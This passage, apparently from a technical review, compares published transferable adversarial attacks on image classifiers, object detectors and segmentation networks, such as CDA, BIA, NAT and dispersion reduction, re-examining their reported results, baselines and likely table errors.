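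VGG-19 is a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, so the 98.97% fooling rate is for a network very similar to the surrogate. The same generator fooled ResNet-152 on 47.90% of images. The single fixed pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 63.40%, even though it was much weaker on both VGG networks. CDA therefore did not improve on older methods for every pair of networks.

The choice of training images mattered less than the choice of networks. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, comics worked better against ResNet-152 than ImageNet photographs did. X-rays were much worse. When Nakka and Salzmann trained CDA on X-rays with the same surrogate, it fooled VGG-16 on 85.6% of images and ResNet-152 on 23.3%, compared with 99.9% and 57.6% when they used paintings. Paintings and comics contain people, objects and varied colour, which a surrogate trained on photographs can respond to in many ways, so the generator can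 learn far more from them than from grey radiographs.

Another reviewer noticed that the predictions shown for the altered images were all "jigsaw puzzle" and asked whether features in the paintings favour that class. If so, part of the attack's success comes from covering every photograph with a similar texture, which could help explain why perturbations transfer across domains.

### With a chest X-ray network as the surrogate

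To test full cross-domain transfer, Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings, comics and X-rays, using the pneumonia detector CheXNet as the surrogate. They then measured fooling rates on ImageNet's validation images. Each cell gives the rates at perturbation budgets of 10, 16 and 32.

| Generator's training images | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gaussian noise) | 23.6 / 33.8 / 61.1% | 18.1 / 25.8 / 47.2% | 17.1 / 23.3 / 39.9% |
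| Paintings | 47.1 / 66.5 / 87.1% | 31.5 / 47.5 / 69.1% | 29.0 / 44.5 / 63.8% |
| Comics | 48.5 / 67.8 / 87.9% | 33.7 / 51.8 / 71.9% | 31.8 / 50.4 / 71.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8 / 62.1 / 88.1% | 22.0 / 34.5 / 62.2% | 20.5 / 31.8 / 59.5% |

At a perturbation budget of 10, the generators fooled the victim classifiers on 20% to 48% of images, compared with 17% to 24% for noise. The generator trained on X-rays, with no pictures of everyday scenes, did only slightly better than noise on two of the three victims. ResNet-50 still classified 67.7% of the altered photographs correctly, against 70.7% of those with noise added. VGG-19 was more vulnerable, with a margin of 17 points over noise, but noise also disturbed it most.

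The paper's conclusion cites success rates of about 88% and 72% for generators trained on X-rays and comics. Both used a perturbation budget of 32, an eighth of the full range of pixel values. Noise alone changed between 40% and 61% of predictions at that strength. The attack exceeded noise by 25 to 32 points in the cited results, which is a real effect but much smaller than the success rates alone suggest. The conclusion also names VGG-16 as a victim model, although the reported results are for VGG-19.

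The noise baseline may also be too weak. Gaussian noise clipped to the budget changes many pixel values by much less than the limit, unless its variance was very large before clipping, whereas the generator's projected output tends to change them by the full amount. Noise that changes every value by the full budget would probably have narrowed the generator's margins over the baseline.

### Did CheXNet begin as an ImageNet network?

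Naseer and colleagues say the attacker in this experiment has no model trained on the victim's data and does not know the victim's label space or data distribution. Zhang and colleagues later called CDA the first attempt at such an attack, with everything taken from the chest X-ray domain, and judged its transfer strength "still moderate".

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) initialised the network with weights from a model pretrained on ImageNet, then trained all its layers on chest X-rays. They also normalised the X-rays with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's training images. If the copy that Naseer and colleagues attacked was trained the same way, it retained some of what it had learned from ImageNet photographs, even though the attacker had no ImageNet classifier or labels.

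It is unclear how much the inherited weights helped. CheXNet is a DenseNet-121, the same architecture as one of the victims, so inherited weights should matter most for that pair. Yet DenseNet-121 was the least affected victim at a budget of 10, where the X-ray generator beat noise by only 3.5 points. That suggests training on X-rays had erased much of the resemblance between the two networks, at least in the parts the attack relied on. Testing a surrogate trained on X-rays from random initial weights would settle the question. The experiment with two halves of ImageNet started from random weights, but both halves were ordinary photographs.

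Repeating the CheXNet experiment also requires retraining the generators. Naseer's *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"* provides pretrained generators for four surrogates, all ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152).

### Victims hardened by adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training defends a classifier by adding images perturbed on several other networks, with their correct labels, to its training data. Naseer and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers hardened this way, as well as ordinary ones. The surrogate was an ordinary Inception-v3, so these are again data-only results. The table gives success rates on 1,000 images at a budget of 16. TI-DIM is a strong iterative attack that computes a new perturbation for every image, here on the same surrogate. In the last column, a Gaussian filter slightly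 blurs the generator's output before the projection.

| Victim | TI-DIM | CDA, paintings | CDA, paintings, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, ordinary | 75.2% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary | 69.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 59.2% | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| Inception-v3, hardened (first version) | 46.9% | 69.3% | 85.2% |
| Inception-v3, hardened (second version) | 47.1% | 74.6% | 83.9% |
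| Inception-ResNet-v2, hardened | 37.4% | 64.8% | 75.9% |

Hardening the victim models reduced the unsmoothed generator's success rate by 25 to 35 percentage points, but it still far outperformed TI-DIM. Naseer and colleagues describe the average gains of 46.6% on ordinary victims and 86.5% on hardened ones as absolute, but they are relative. On the hardened victims, the average success rate rose from 43.8% to 81.7%, a gain of 38 percentage points.

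As the number of training epochs grew, the generator fooled the ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 more often and the hardened version less often. Its output was fairly smooth after one epoch and had strong local patterns by the tenth. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which was trained only against an ordinary classifier, converging on the kind of perturbation that the hardened classifiers had been trained on. The cruder patterns it produces early in training are less similar to those perturbations.

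The effect of smoothing fits this explanation. A filter three pixels wide removed some of the fine local pattern, which weakened the attack slightly on ordinary networks and strengthened it on hardened ones. Wider filters removed so much of the pattern that the attack weakened on both. These results don't test the explanation directly, because they would also occur if hardened networks simply relied less on fine detail.

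Naseer and colleagues got their best results on hardened victims by stopping training early and tuning the filter width against the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2. They tuned the width on the same 1,000 images they used for the final scores. An attacker without access to the victim would have to tune these settings on another hardened network, and might do worse.

The table lists success rates of 60.3%, 58.8% and 42.8% on the three hardened victims for the smoothed generator trained on comics. It lists the same three numbers for TI-DIM with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The results also depend on the choice of images and measure. On a separate set of 5,000 ImageNet images, the unsmoothed paintings generator raised the error rate of the first hardened Inception-v3 by 33.9 points at the same budget of 16, about half of the 69.3% success rate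 in the table.

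## Do attacks built on ImageNet work on models for birds, cars or digits?

A generator trained only on ImageNet photographs, against an ImageNet classifier, can cut a CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 74% to 22%, but it lowers a house-number classifier's accuracy by less than 6 points. Both results come from the Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) of Zhang and colleagues. BIA reverses the direction of the chest X-ray experiment by training on a very large public dataset and attacking models trained on narrower ones, so it is also full cross-domain transfer.

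### A loss on the surrogate's middle layer

BIA keeps CDA's generator and projection, but its loss compares activations partway through the surrogate instead of class scores. If $f^L(x)$ is the list of all activations at layer $L$, the generator learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{f^L(x')\cdot f^L(x)}{\|f^L(x')\|\,\|f^L(x)\|}$$

where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one. This is the cosine similarity that CD-MTA's loss also uses, with a value of 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. In VGG-16 the chosen layer is the third of five pooling layers, where a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels yields about 200,000 activations. None of them can be negative, because the preceding step sets negative values to zero. The loss therefore bottoms out at 0, when the altered image activates nothing that the original did.

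The loss needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues chose a middle layer because such layers are thought to respond to general patterns that networks for other categories also use, and their comparison of layers broadly supports this choice. They trained a separate generator against each of four ImageNet surrogates (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) in a single pass through 1.2 million photographs, with a perturbation budget of 10. They retrained CDA on the same photographs for comparison.

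### Random normalisation and attention

Zhang and colleagues also tested two additions. One addresses differences in brightness and contrast between datasets. A classifier usually standardises an image first, by subtracting a fixed mean $\mu$ from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. Random normalisation (RN) changes this during training:

$$RN(x) = \sigma\cdot\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'}+\mu$$

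Here $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are random draws. The surrogate's own standardisation cancels the outer $\sigma$ and $\mu$, so the surrogate works on $(x-\mu')/\sigma'$. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the draws for $\sigma'$ centre on 0.75, while ImageNet's usual value is about 0.225. The surrogate therefore receives both the image and the perturbation at less than a third of their normal strength. So RN lowers the contrast throughout as well as varying it at random, and the lowering seems to matter. Moving the centre of $\sigma'$ from 0.25, close to the usual value, to 0.75 lowered the average accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft victims by a further 3.16 points. Ordinary augmentation with random crops, flips and colour changes weakened the attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the victims' average accuracy was 62.29% with this augmentation, compared with 58.71% for plain BIA and 47.78% with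 RN.

The other addition, domain-agnostic attention (DA), concerns the surrogate's channels. Each of the $C$ channels at layer $L$ is a grid that shows where in the image one pattern occurs. On a photograph of a bird, some of VGG-16's channels respond to the bird and others mostly to the background. DA averages them into one map,

$$A^L = \frac{\big|\sum_{i=1}^{C} f^L_i(x)\big|}{C}$$

and multiplies every channel by it before computing the cosine, so that the loss concentrates on places where many channels agree. Zhang and colleagues show the averaged map for a photograph of a car, and it closely resembles the map from a network trained on cars. That is one picture, so it illustrates the idea without establishing it.

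### Seven datasets, very different damage

The table gives accuracy after attacks that use VGG-16 as the surrogate. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are means over three victim models per dataset, a ResNet-50, an SENet-154 and an SE-ResNet-101. The last two reweight their channels as they process an image.

| Victim's dataset | Pixels per side | Classes | Unaltered | CDA | BIA | BIA + RN | BIA + DA |
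|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 93.78% | 66.41% | 57.38% | 52.81% | 55.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 74.27% | 32.37% | 22.47% | 20.82% | 21.71% |
| STL-10 | 96 | 10 | 77.59% | 72.91% | 69.45% | 67.55% | 70.00% |
| SVHN | 32 | 10 | 96.03% | 92.17% | 90.44% | 88.03% | 91.76% |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 448 | 200 | 86.9% | 67.7% | 47.9% | 42.5% | 39.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 448 | 196 | 93.6% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 48.9% | 47.7% |
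| FGVC Aircraft | 448 | 100 | 92.1% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 38.2% | 34.7% |

BIA removed 70% of the CIFAR-100 model's original accuracy and 6% of the SVHN model's. Image size does not explain the difference, since both datasets have images of 32 by 32 pixels. The number of classes alone does not explain it either, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, like SVHN, and the model's accuracy there fell by 36 points. SVHN's low contrast should, if anything, have made the attack stronger. A possible reason is that a digit classifier relies on the coarse shape of a few strokes, which a texture learned from photographs of animals and objects leaves largely intact. The STL-10 result weakens this explanation, because that dataset contains ordinary photographs of objects and accuracy still fell by only 8 points.

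Zhang and colleagues' tables have no row for random noise, so the small effects are hard to interpret. Random noise of the same size might account for some or all of the 5.6 points lost on SVHN. It is less likely to explain the CIFAR-100 result or the losses on the bird and aircraft victims, whose accuracy roughly halved. Their strongest evidence is the comparison between attacks with the same perturbation budget. PGD, which took 100 gradient steps per image on the VGG-16 surrogate, left the nine bird, car and aircraft victims with an average accuracy of 84.30%, while BIA left them with 51.07%.

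BIA differs from PGD both in training a generator and in attacking activations instead of class scores. Two of the other attacks in the comparison change only one of these. SSP optimises each image separately but distorts activations, while CDA trains a generator but uses class scores. Averaged over all four surrogates, the nine victims had the following accuracy, starting from 90.85% on unaltered images:

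| | Loss on class scores | Loss on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for each image | PGD: 83.1% | SSP: 62.3% |
| Trained generator | CDA: 63.2% | BIA: 46.5% |

Either change alone lowers accuracy by about 20 points, and the two together lower it by about 37. The attacks also differ in other details, so the split is approximate, but it suggests that BIA's advantage over CDA comes from the layer it attacks.

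DA helped more on the three 448-pixel datasets (birds, cars and aircraft), and RN helped more on the four smaller ones. Across the four surrogates, RN lowered the fine-grained average from BIA's 46.52% to 39.33%, and DA lowered it to 36.42%. On the small images DA changed almost nothing, except on SVHN, where it weakened the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reflects the victims' preprocessing. Their CIFAR, STL-10 and SVHN models standardise images with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the bird, car and aircraft models use ImageNet's values, so RN has a mismatch to correct only on the small images. They also point to the small images' low resolution, which yields coarser activations. Combining DA and RN gave mixed results, helping with VGG-16, for example, but not with DenseNet-169.

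Five more training runs of BIA's VGG-16 generator, from different random starts, gave standard deviations of at most 0.31 points on the four small-image victims and up to 1.86 on the fine-grained ones. The gaps between BIA and CDA in the table are mostly far larger than that, but the average difference on the small images between plain BIA (59.94%) and BIA with DA (59.66%) is not.

### The surrogate matters as much as the method

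Plain BIA reduced the accuracy of the nine fine-grained victims to 29.23% with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, 51.07% with VGG-16 and 58.71% with VGG-19. On the small images, however, the two VGG surrogates gave the strongest attacks and DenseNet-169 the weakest. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's domain therefore cannot tell in advance which surrogate to use.

Training one generator against all four surrogates at once reduces that risk. Switching from a generator trained against VGG-16 alone to the combined one lowered the accuracy of the attacked SENet-154 classifiers from 52.99% to 29.15% on birds and from 60.31% to 36.87% on aircraft. The drop was modest on the small images, from 57.38% to 54.96% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.44% to 85.85% on SVHN.

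Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ImageNet was necessary by training a generator on 5,794 bird photographs from CUB-200-2011, with a bird classifier as the surrogate. The generator lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 11 points to 82.62%, whereas the one trained with ImageNet and VGG-16 had lowered it by 36 points. SVHN accuracy fell to 91.67%. The bird generator was much more effective on other large photographs, lowering the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers from 74% to 44% and that of two aircraft classifiers from about 92% to 57.90%.

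They concluded that an attacker needs a large collection such as ImageNet. The experiment doesn't clearly show this, because it changed the surrogate, the variety of the images and their number all at once. If the generator trained on birds, like the others, made a single pass over its images in batches of 16, it received about 360 updates, compared with roughly 75,000 on ImageNet. More passes over the same bird images might have closed part of the gap.

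### What later attacks changed

Most of BIA's successors keep the generator, the single pass through ImageNet and the middle-layer loss, and alter one piece of the recipe.

Nakka and Salzmann proposed the LTP attack in 2021, in the same work that retested GAP and CDA, and at about the same time as BIA appeared. LTP maximises the squared distance between the two sets of activations, $\|f^L(x)-f^L(x')\|^2$, whereas BIA lowers their cosine similarity. Suppose a layer has only two activations, with values 2 and 1, and the perturbation halves them both. The squared distance rises from 0 to 1.25, but the cosine stays at 1 because the direction has not changed. LTP can therefore increase its loss just by making activations stronger or weaker, while BIA has to change their relative sizes.

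**Help from a language model.** GAMA (2022), designed for scenes that contain several objects, adds a loss based on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to place matching pictures and texts close together. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (PDCL) uses CLIP more fully. It adds this term to BIA's cosine loss:

$$\|\phi'-\tau'\|^2 + \max\big(0,\ \alpha-\|\phi'-\tau\|\big)^2$$

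Here $\phi'$, $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are CLIP's representations of the altered image, the correct class name and an unsuitable class name, which is the least similar of 16 candidates picked at random. Minimising the sum pulls the altered image towards the wrong description and pushes it away from the right one until their distance reaches the margin $\alpha$. PDCL also replaces the hand-written phrasing around the class name with word vectors learned in advance. The reported gain over GAMA is 1.87 percentage points with the new loss alone and 4.65 with the learned vectors added.

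Unlike BIA, PDCL needs a correct label for every training image. Both CLIP-based attacks also loosen the assumption that the attacker knows only ImageNet, because CLIP was trained on 400 million web images, which very probably include many birds, cars and aircraft.

FACL (2024) manipulates the frequency components of images during training, which separate gradual changes in brightness from fine detail. It also applies a contrastive loss to the surrogate model's activations in the frequency domain.

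*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the surrogate classifier trained on labels with two vision transformers trained on ImageNet without labels. DINO learned to give similar representations to different views of one picture, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. A transformer computes a query and a key for each patch and compares them to determine how much each patch should draw on the others. The attack, dSVA, perturbs an image so that DINO's keys and MAE's queries at the second-to-last layer have lower cosine similarity to those of the original image. It gives extra weight to the patches the transformer attends to.

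On ImageNet victims, dSVA with a budget of 10 fooled ResNet-50 on 81.7% of 1,000 images and the transformer Swin-B on 59.8%. BIA, using an ordinary transformer trained with labels as its surrogate, fooled them on 21.8% and 8.9%. CDA with that same surrogate reached 74.3% and 62.1%, so a middle-layer loss is not always better when the surrogate is a transformer. For victims trained on other datasets, Wu and colleagues report that dSVA improves on CDA and BIA by roughly 6% on average, with some exceptions.

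Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined how LTP's generator affects VGG-16. At the attacked layer, 424 of 512 channels hardly changed between the original and the altered image. The channels that changed most all respond to similar circular textures, and the perturbations were covered in such circles whatever the input. Such an attack depends on the victim model being sensitive to one texture. Their method, NAT (Neuron Attack for Transferability), instead trains a separate generator for each channel, which the paper calls a neuron, using the squared distance on that channel alone.

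Training all 512 generators in full would have taken too much computation, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each on about 3% of ImageNet, which took 15 minutes per generator. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier, and trained only the top 40 on all of ImageNet. NAT's single-try score uses the top-ranked generator.

A method published at ICLR in 2026 leaves the surrogate's loss unchanged and constrains the generator's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues had found that a generator's early downsampling layers extract the image's features and its middle blocks add most of the noise. The 2026 method keeps a second copy of the generator, whose weights are a slow running average of the first copy's, and penalises the first copy when its activations in the first two middle blocks drift from the second's. This preserves the object's rough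 outline in those blocks, so later blocks place more of the noise on the object. Combined with BIA's loss, the method brings the nine fine-grained victims to about 47% accuracy. It lowers accuracy by a further 2.5 points when added to GAMA and by no more than 1 point when added to PDCL, apparently because CLIP's guidance already serves a similar purpose.

Its evaluation includes an accidental correction rate, the share of originally misclassified images that the perturbation moves to the right label. At a budget of 4, this rate was 14.4%, while 7.9% of originally correct images became wrong. Accuracy still fell by about 6 points, to 84.95%, because only about 9% of the images were misclassified to begin with.

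### Birds, cars and aircraft as a common test

Zhang and colleagues' nine fine-grained victim models have become the standard comparison, usually with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. The victims were probably pretrained on ImageNet, which complicates every score on this test. The table groups Nakka and Alahi's results by victim architecture, averaged over the three datasets, except for the BIA with DA row, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. The two papers' scores for plain BIA differ by only 0.14 points on average, so the rows are reasonably comparable.

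| Attack | ResNet-50 | SENet-154 | SE-ResNet-101 | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
| GAP | 70.4% | 68.3% | 70.6% | 69.8% |
| CDA | 71.9% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| BIA | 33.7% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.9% |
| LTP | 24.1% | 59.9% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| FACL | 23.7% | 53.9% | 54.6% | 44.1% |
| BIA + DA | 20.9% | 49.2% | 51.9% | 40.7% |
| NAT, one try | 30.2% | 40.7% | 51.9% | 40.9% |

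Moving from class scores (CDA) to middle-layer activations (BIA) improves results by about 20 points, and later changes add at most 10. NAT's 40.94% is clearly better than plain BIA, but Nakka and Alahi did not include the 2022 version with DA, which does equally well on this test. NAT's advantage is mostly on SENet-154, and on ResNet-50 it does worse than LTP, FACL and BIA with DA.

Grouping by architecture also avoids a probable error in the original table, where FACL's car and aircraft scores appear to be swapped. For SENet-154, every other attack in the table leaves the car classifier more accurate than the aircraft classifier, but FACL's scores are 52.01% for cars and 65.71% for aircraft. Zhang and colleagues list cars before aircraft, while Nakka and Alahi list them after, so FACL's scores may still be in the older order. A swap would not affect averages over all three datasets.

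The ranking relies on VGG-16 as the surrogate, and it is unknown whether the methods would keep the same order with a better one. With DenseNet-169, plain BIA reached 29.23% and BIA with DA reached 20.75% in a single try, both well below anything in the table. Changing the surrogate helped more than three years of improvements to the losses.

### Why ten tries give a different measure

Nakka and Alahi also report an average accuracy of 17.97% when NAT uses its ten best generators, and 12.38% when it uses all 40. For these scores, an image counts as correctly classified only if the victim gets all ten (or 40) altered versions of it right.

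The 40.94% figure measures transfer with one fixed perturbation, while the 17.97% figure counts an attack as successful if any of ten perturbations works, so the second attack must be at least as damaging. The second attack also requires an attacker who can submit each image up to ten times and tell which version worked. That makes it a query attack, though one with at most ten queries per image, and places it outside the setting defined by Zhang and colleagues, which rules out queries.

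The other attacks had one try per image, and even random noise would score better with ten tries than with one. The gap between 17.97% and BIA's 50.9% therefore reflects both NAT's generators and its extra attempts. A fair comparison would also allow BIA ten versions of each image, made for example with generators trained against different surrogates or at different layers.

The ten-try score does reflect diversity to some extent. If every version had failed on 41% of images independently, ten versions would have left the victims with an accuracy near 0.01%. The actual 17.97% means that certain images resist most of the generators. Resistance also varies with the victim, as ten tries left the three ResNet-50 victims at 6.7% on average and the SE-ResNet-101 victims at 32.6%.

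The choice of generators also affects the multi-try scores. When Nakka and Alahi ranked the generators on ResNet-152 instead of DenseNet-121, accuracy after 40 tries fell from 13.6% to 9.5%. They caution that all the fine-grained victim models are built on ResNet-type networks, which may favour a ranking made on a ResNet. Their main results report 12.38% for 40 tries with the DenseNet-121 ranking, and they do not explain why this differs from the 13.6%.

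## How does disturbing a network's middle layers attack any task?

Image classifiers, object detectors and segmentation networks often start with the same kind of backbone, a long stack of layers that turns pixels into activations. They differ mainly in the head, the final part that turns activations into the task's output. Developers commonly take the backbone from an ImageNet classifier and keep training it for the new task. A perturbation that corrupts the activations of one such backbone may therefore corrupt those of another, even if their heads perform different tasks.

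### What a loss on the output needs

The cross-entropy loss used in the gradient attacks is computed from a label and one score for each class, so its gradient favours changes that raise one class's score above another's. A change that switches a classifier's answer from "leopard" to "jaguar" may not stop a detector from finding an animal in the image. A loss on the activations $f^k(x)$ at layer $k$, like BIA's, does not depend on a list of classes, because every image produces activations.

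Attacks that maximise an output loss can still damage other tasks, because the gradient passes through the middle layers to reach the pixels. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, measured how much two classification attacks distorted the surrogate's activations. As the plain iterative attack took more steps, the distortion shrank and the altered images fooled a second classifier less often. Adding momentum kept the distortion high and improved transfer. They concluded that an attack should maximise the distortion directly. However, a correlation from two attacks on one pair of networks is modest evidence for this.

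### Three ways to distort activations

**Feature distance.** Their method, neural representation distortion (NRD), solves

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big\|f^k(x')-f^k(x)\big\|_2$$

The distance is zero at the original image and has no usable gradient there, so the attack first adds random noise. It then takes up to 100 signed gradient steps, clipping the perturbation to the budget after each one. The surrogate is VGG-16 and the layer is conv3-3, the last convolution before the pooling layer that BIA later attacked.

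Zhou and colleagues' attack from the same year, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), also increases feature distance, but keeps the classification loss. In outline, it maximises

$$L(x',y)+\lambda\sum_k \big\|f^k(x')-f^k(x)\big\|_2^2 + \text{a term that favours smooth perturbations}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the feature term. The attacker therefore still needs a label $y$ from the surrogate's own list. The table compares the two on ImageNet classifiers, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and 1,000 images. Each cell gives the victim's accuracy after the attack. MI-FGSM is the iterative attack with momentum, and DIM also randomly transforms the image at each step.

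| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3, hardened | Inception-ResNet-v2, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 96.1% | 90.2% | 96.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 16.9% | 24.9% | 42.5% | 64.2% |
| DIM | 12.9% | 20.6% | 32.1% | 56.3% |
| TAP | 23.9% | 23.9% | 41.9% | 63.8% |
| NRD | 5.1% | 15.6% | 54.2% | 75.3% |

NRD was the strongest attack on the ordinary classifiers and the weakest on the two hardened by ensemble adversarial training. Its lead also seems to depend on using VGG-16 as the surrogate. Naseer and colleagues found that Inception and ResNet surrogates did not allow enough distortion within the budget. On CIFAR-10, where they used a small surrogate trained on that dataset, NRD was weaker than the momentum attack, leaving a residual network with 24.0% accuracy rather than 16.6%.

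Self-supervised perturbation (SSP), which Naseer and co-authors published in 2020, uses essentially the same feature distance. Zhang and colleagues describe it as part of a defence that uses the perturbed images for training. The method is called "self-supervised" because it uses the image's own activations instead of a label.

**Dispersion reduction.** Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, started from an analogy with contrast. Lowering a picture's contrast makes objects hard to recognise, so lowering the "contrast" of a feature map (the grid of activations at one layer) should have a similar effect on later layers. They measured contrast by the standard deviation of the layer's $n$ activations $a_i$, whose mean is $\bar a$:

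$$g(a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i}=\frac{a_i-\bar a}{(n-1)\,g(a)}$$

The attack changes the pixels to make $g$ as small as the perturbation budget allows. The gradient of $g$ with respect to each activation is proportional to the activation's difference from the mean, so high activations fall and low ones rise.

**An example with four activations.** A feature map with the values 0, 2, 4 and 10 has a mean of 4. The squared deviations add up to 56, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{56/3}=4.32$. The table compares this map with four altered versions. The last column gives the score of a linear head that subtracts the first activation from the fourth.

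| Activations | Standard deviation | Distance from original | Cosine with original | Head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 10 (original) | 4.32 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 4, 7 (halfway to the mean) | 2.16 | 3.74 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 (uniform) | 0 | 7.48 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0, 4, 8, 20 (doubled) | 8.64 | 10.95 | 1 | 20 |
| 10, 4, 2, 0 (reversed) | 4.32 | 14.42 | 0.13 | −10 |

Dispersion reduction aims for the uniform map, and reversing the map does not improve that objective, although reversal damages the head's score more. Feature distance increases with any large change, while BIA's cosine loss does not change when the map is doubled. In a real attack, the pixel budget limits how far the activations can move, so the standard deviation falls only part of the way to zero.

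### Why flattening should hurt, and a gap in the argument

Lu and colleagues support their intuition with a linear argument. Suppose a later layer computes a score $y_c=\sum_i w_i a_i$ for a useful feature. A small step that reduces the standard deviation changes the score by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{g(a)}$$

The score is high when large weights coincide with large activations, because their covariance is then positive. The score falls when the disturbance reduces that covariance. This holds whatever $y_c$ stands for, so the paper concludes that the attack does not depend on the task.

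Flattening the map lowers the correct class's score, but doesn't necessarily put a wrong class ahead of it. Suppose a rival class also has weights that add up to zero and scores 6 on the original map. Halving every deviation from the mean reduces the two scores from 10 and 6 to 5 and 3, so the classifier gives the same label. A detector, however, normally reports an object only if its score is high enough, and flattening can push the score below that level. This fits the examples that Lu and colleagues show, in which objects mostly vanish from the output of detectors and segmentation networks.

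### Results on detectors and segmentation networks

Naseer and colleagues tested NRD on the detector RetinaNet with about 40,500 COCO images. RetinaNet's mean average precision fell from 53.78 to 22.75 at a perturbation budget of 8 and to 5.16 at a budget of 16. On 233 frames of driving video, SegNet-Basic, a small segmentation network, labelled 79.70% of pixels correctly before the attack. This fell to 52.48% at a budget of 8 and 32.59% at a budget of 16. JPEG compression of the altered images did not restore RetinaNet's score. The strongest smoothing filter raised it only to 9.56 at a budget of 16, and lowered the score on unaltered images to 42.79. Naseer and colleagues did not compare NRD with other attacks on these two tasks or report a noise baseline.

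Lu and colleagues compared dispersion reduction (DR) with four classification-loss attacks: PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM, which adds gradient smoothing to DIM. They tested five detectors and two segmentation networks, using ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and a budget of 16 throughout. In the table, the surrogate is VGG-16 at layer conv3-3, and every attack takes 100 steps. "Best rival" is the lowest score left by any of the four classification-loss attacks.

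| Victim | COCO, best rival | COCO, DR | ImageNet, best rival | ImageNet, DR | Drop under DR on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (mAP) | 19.0 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 83.0 |
| RetinaNet (mAP) | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 96.4 |
| SSD (mAP) | 6.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 95.9 |
| Faster R-CNN (mAP) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 98.8 |
| Mask R-CNN (mAP) | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 98.5 |
| DeepLabv3 (mIoU) | 19.9 | 17.2 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 83.5 |
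| FCN (mIoU) | 16.2 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 12.4 | 87.6 |

Lu and colleagues report the drop in score only for ImageNet. Those 5,000 images have no complete annotations, so they treated each victim's output on the unaltered image as the correct answer, which puts the starting score at 100. For the 1,000 COCO images, they give scores after the attack but not before it. The missing scores matter because the VGG-16 attack produced images of only 224 by 224 pixels, and detectors do worse on small images even without an attack. They don't report a noise baseline either.

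Attacks with a classification loss also badly damaged most of these victims. Even plain PGD brought Faster R-CNN down to 4.9 on COCO. Across all three surrogates and two datasets, COCO and the smaller PASCAL VOC, the detectors' average score was 12.8 after dispersion reduction. Lu and colleagues compare this with 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best rival, but their averages for the rivals combine runs of 20 small steps with runs of 100 larger ones. With 100 steps for every attack, TI-DIM averages 14.7 and PGD averages 20.7. For segmentation, the best rival then averages about 23.3, against 20.0 for dispersion reduction. Dispersion reduction therefore consistently beats the best rival by roughly 13% to 14%, well short of the 52% and 31% that Lu and colleagues claim in their introduction.

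The choice of surrogate affected the result more. The detectors' average score after dispersion reduction was 9.8 with VGG-16 and 17.5 with Inception-v3.

Lu and colleagues also found no sign of overfitting when classification attacks took more steps, although extra steps often reduce transfer between classifiers. Part of the gain between their two main settings arises because 20 steps of size 1 add up to barely more than the budget of 16, while 100 steps of size 4 add up to 25 times the budget.

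The middle layer is not always the best one to attack, although that is the usual advice. *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, compared a shallow, a middle and a deep layer on 1,000 ImageNet images. Attacking the middle layer did the most damage in five of the eight combinations of surrogate and victim. But with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, attacking the deep layer worked better against both detectors. It lowered RetinaNet to 20.5 mAP, while attacking the middle layer lowered it to 29.5.

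### Why the same method fails on birds and cars

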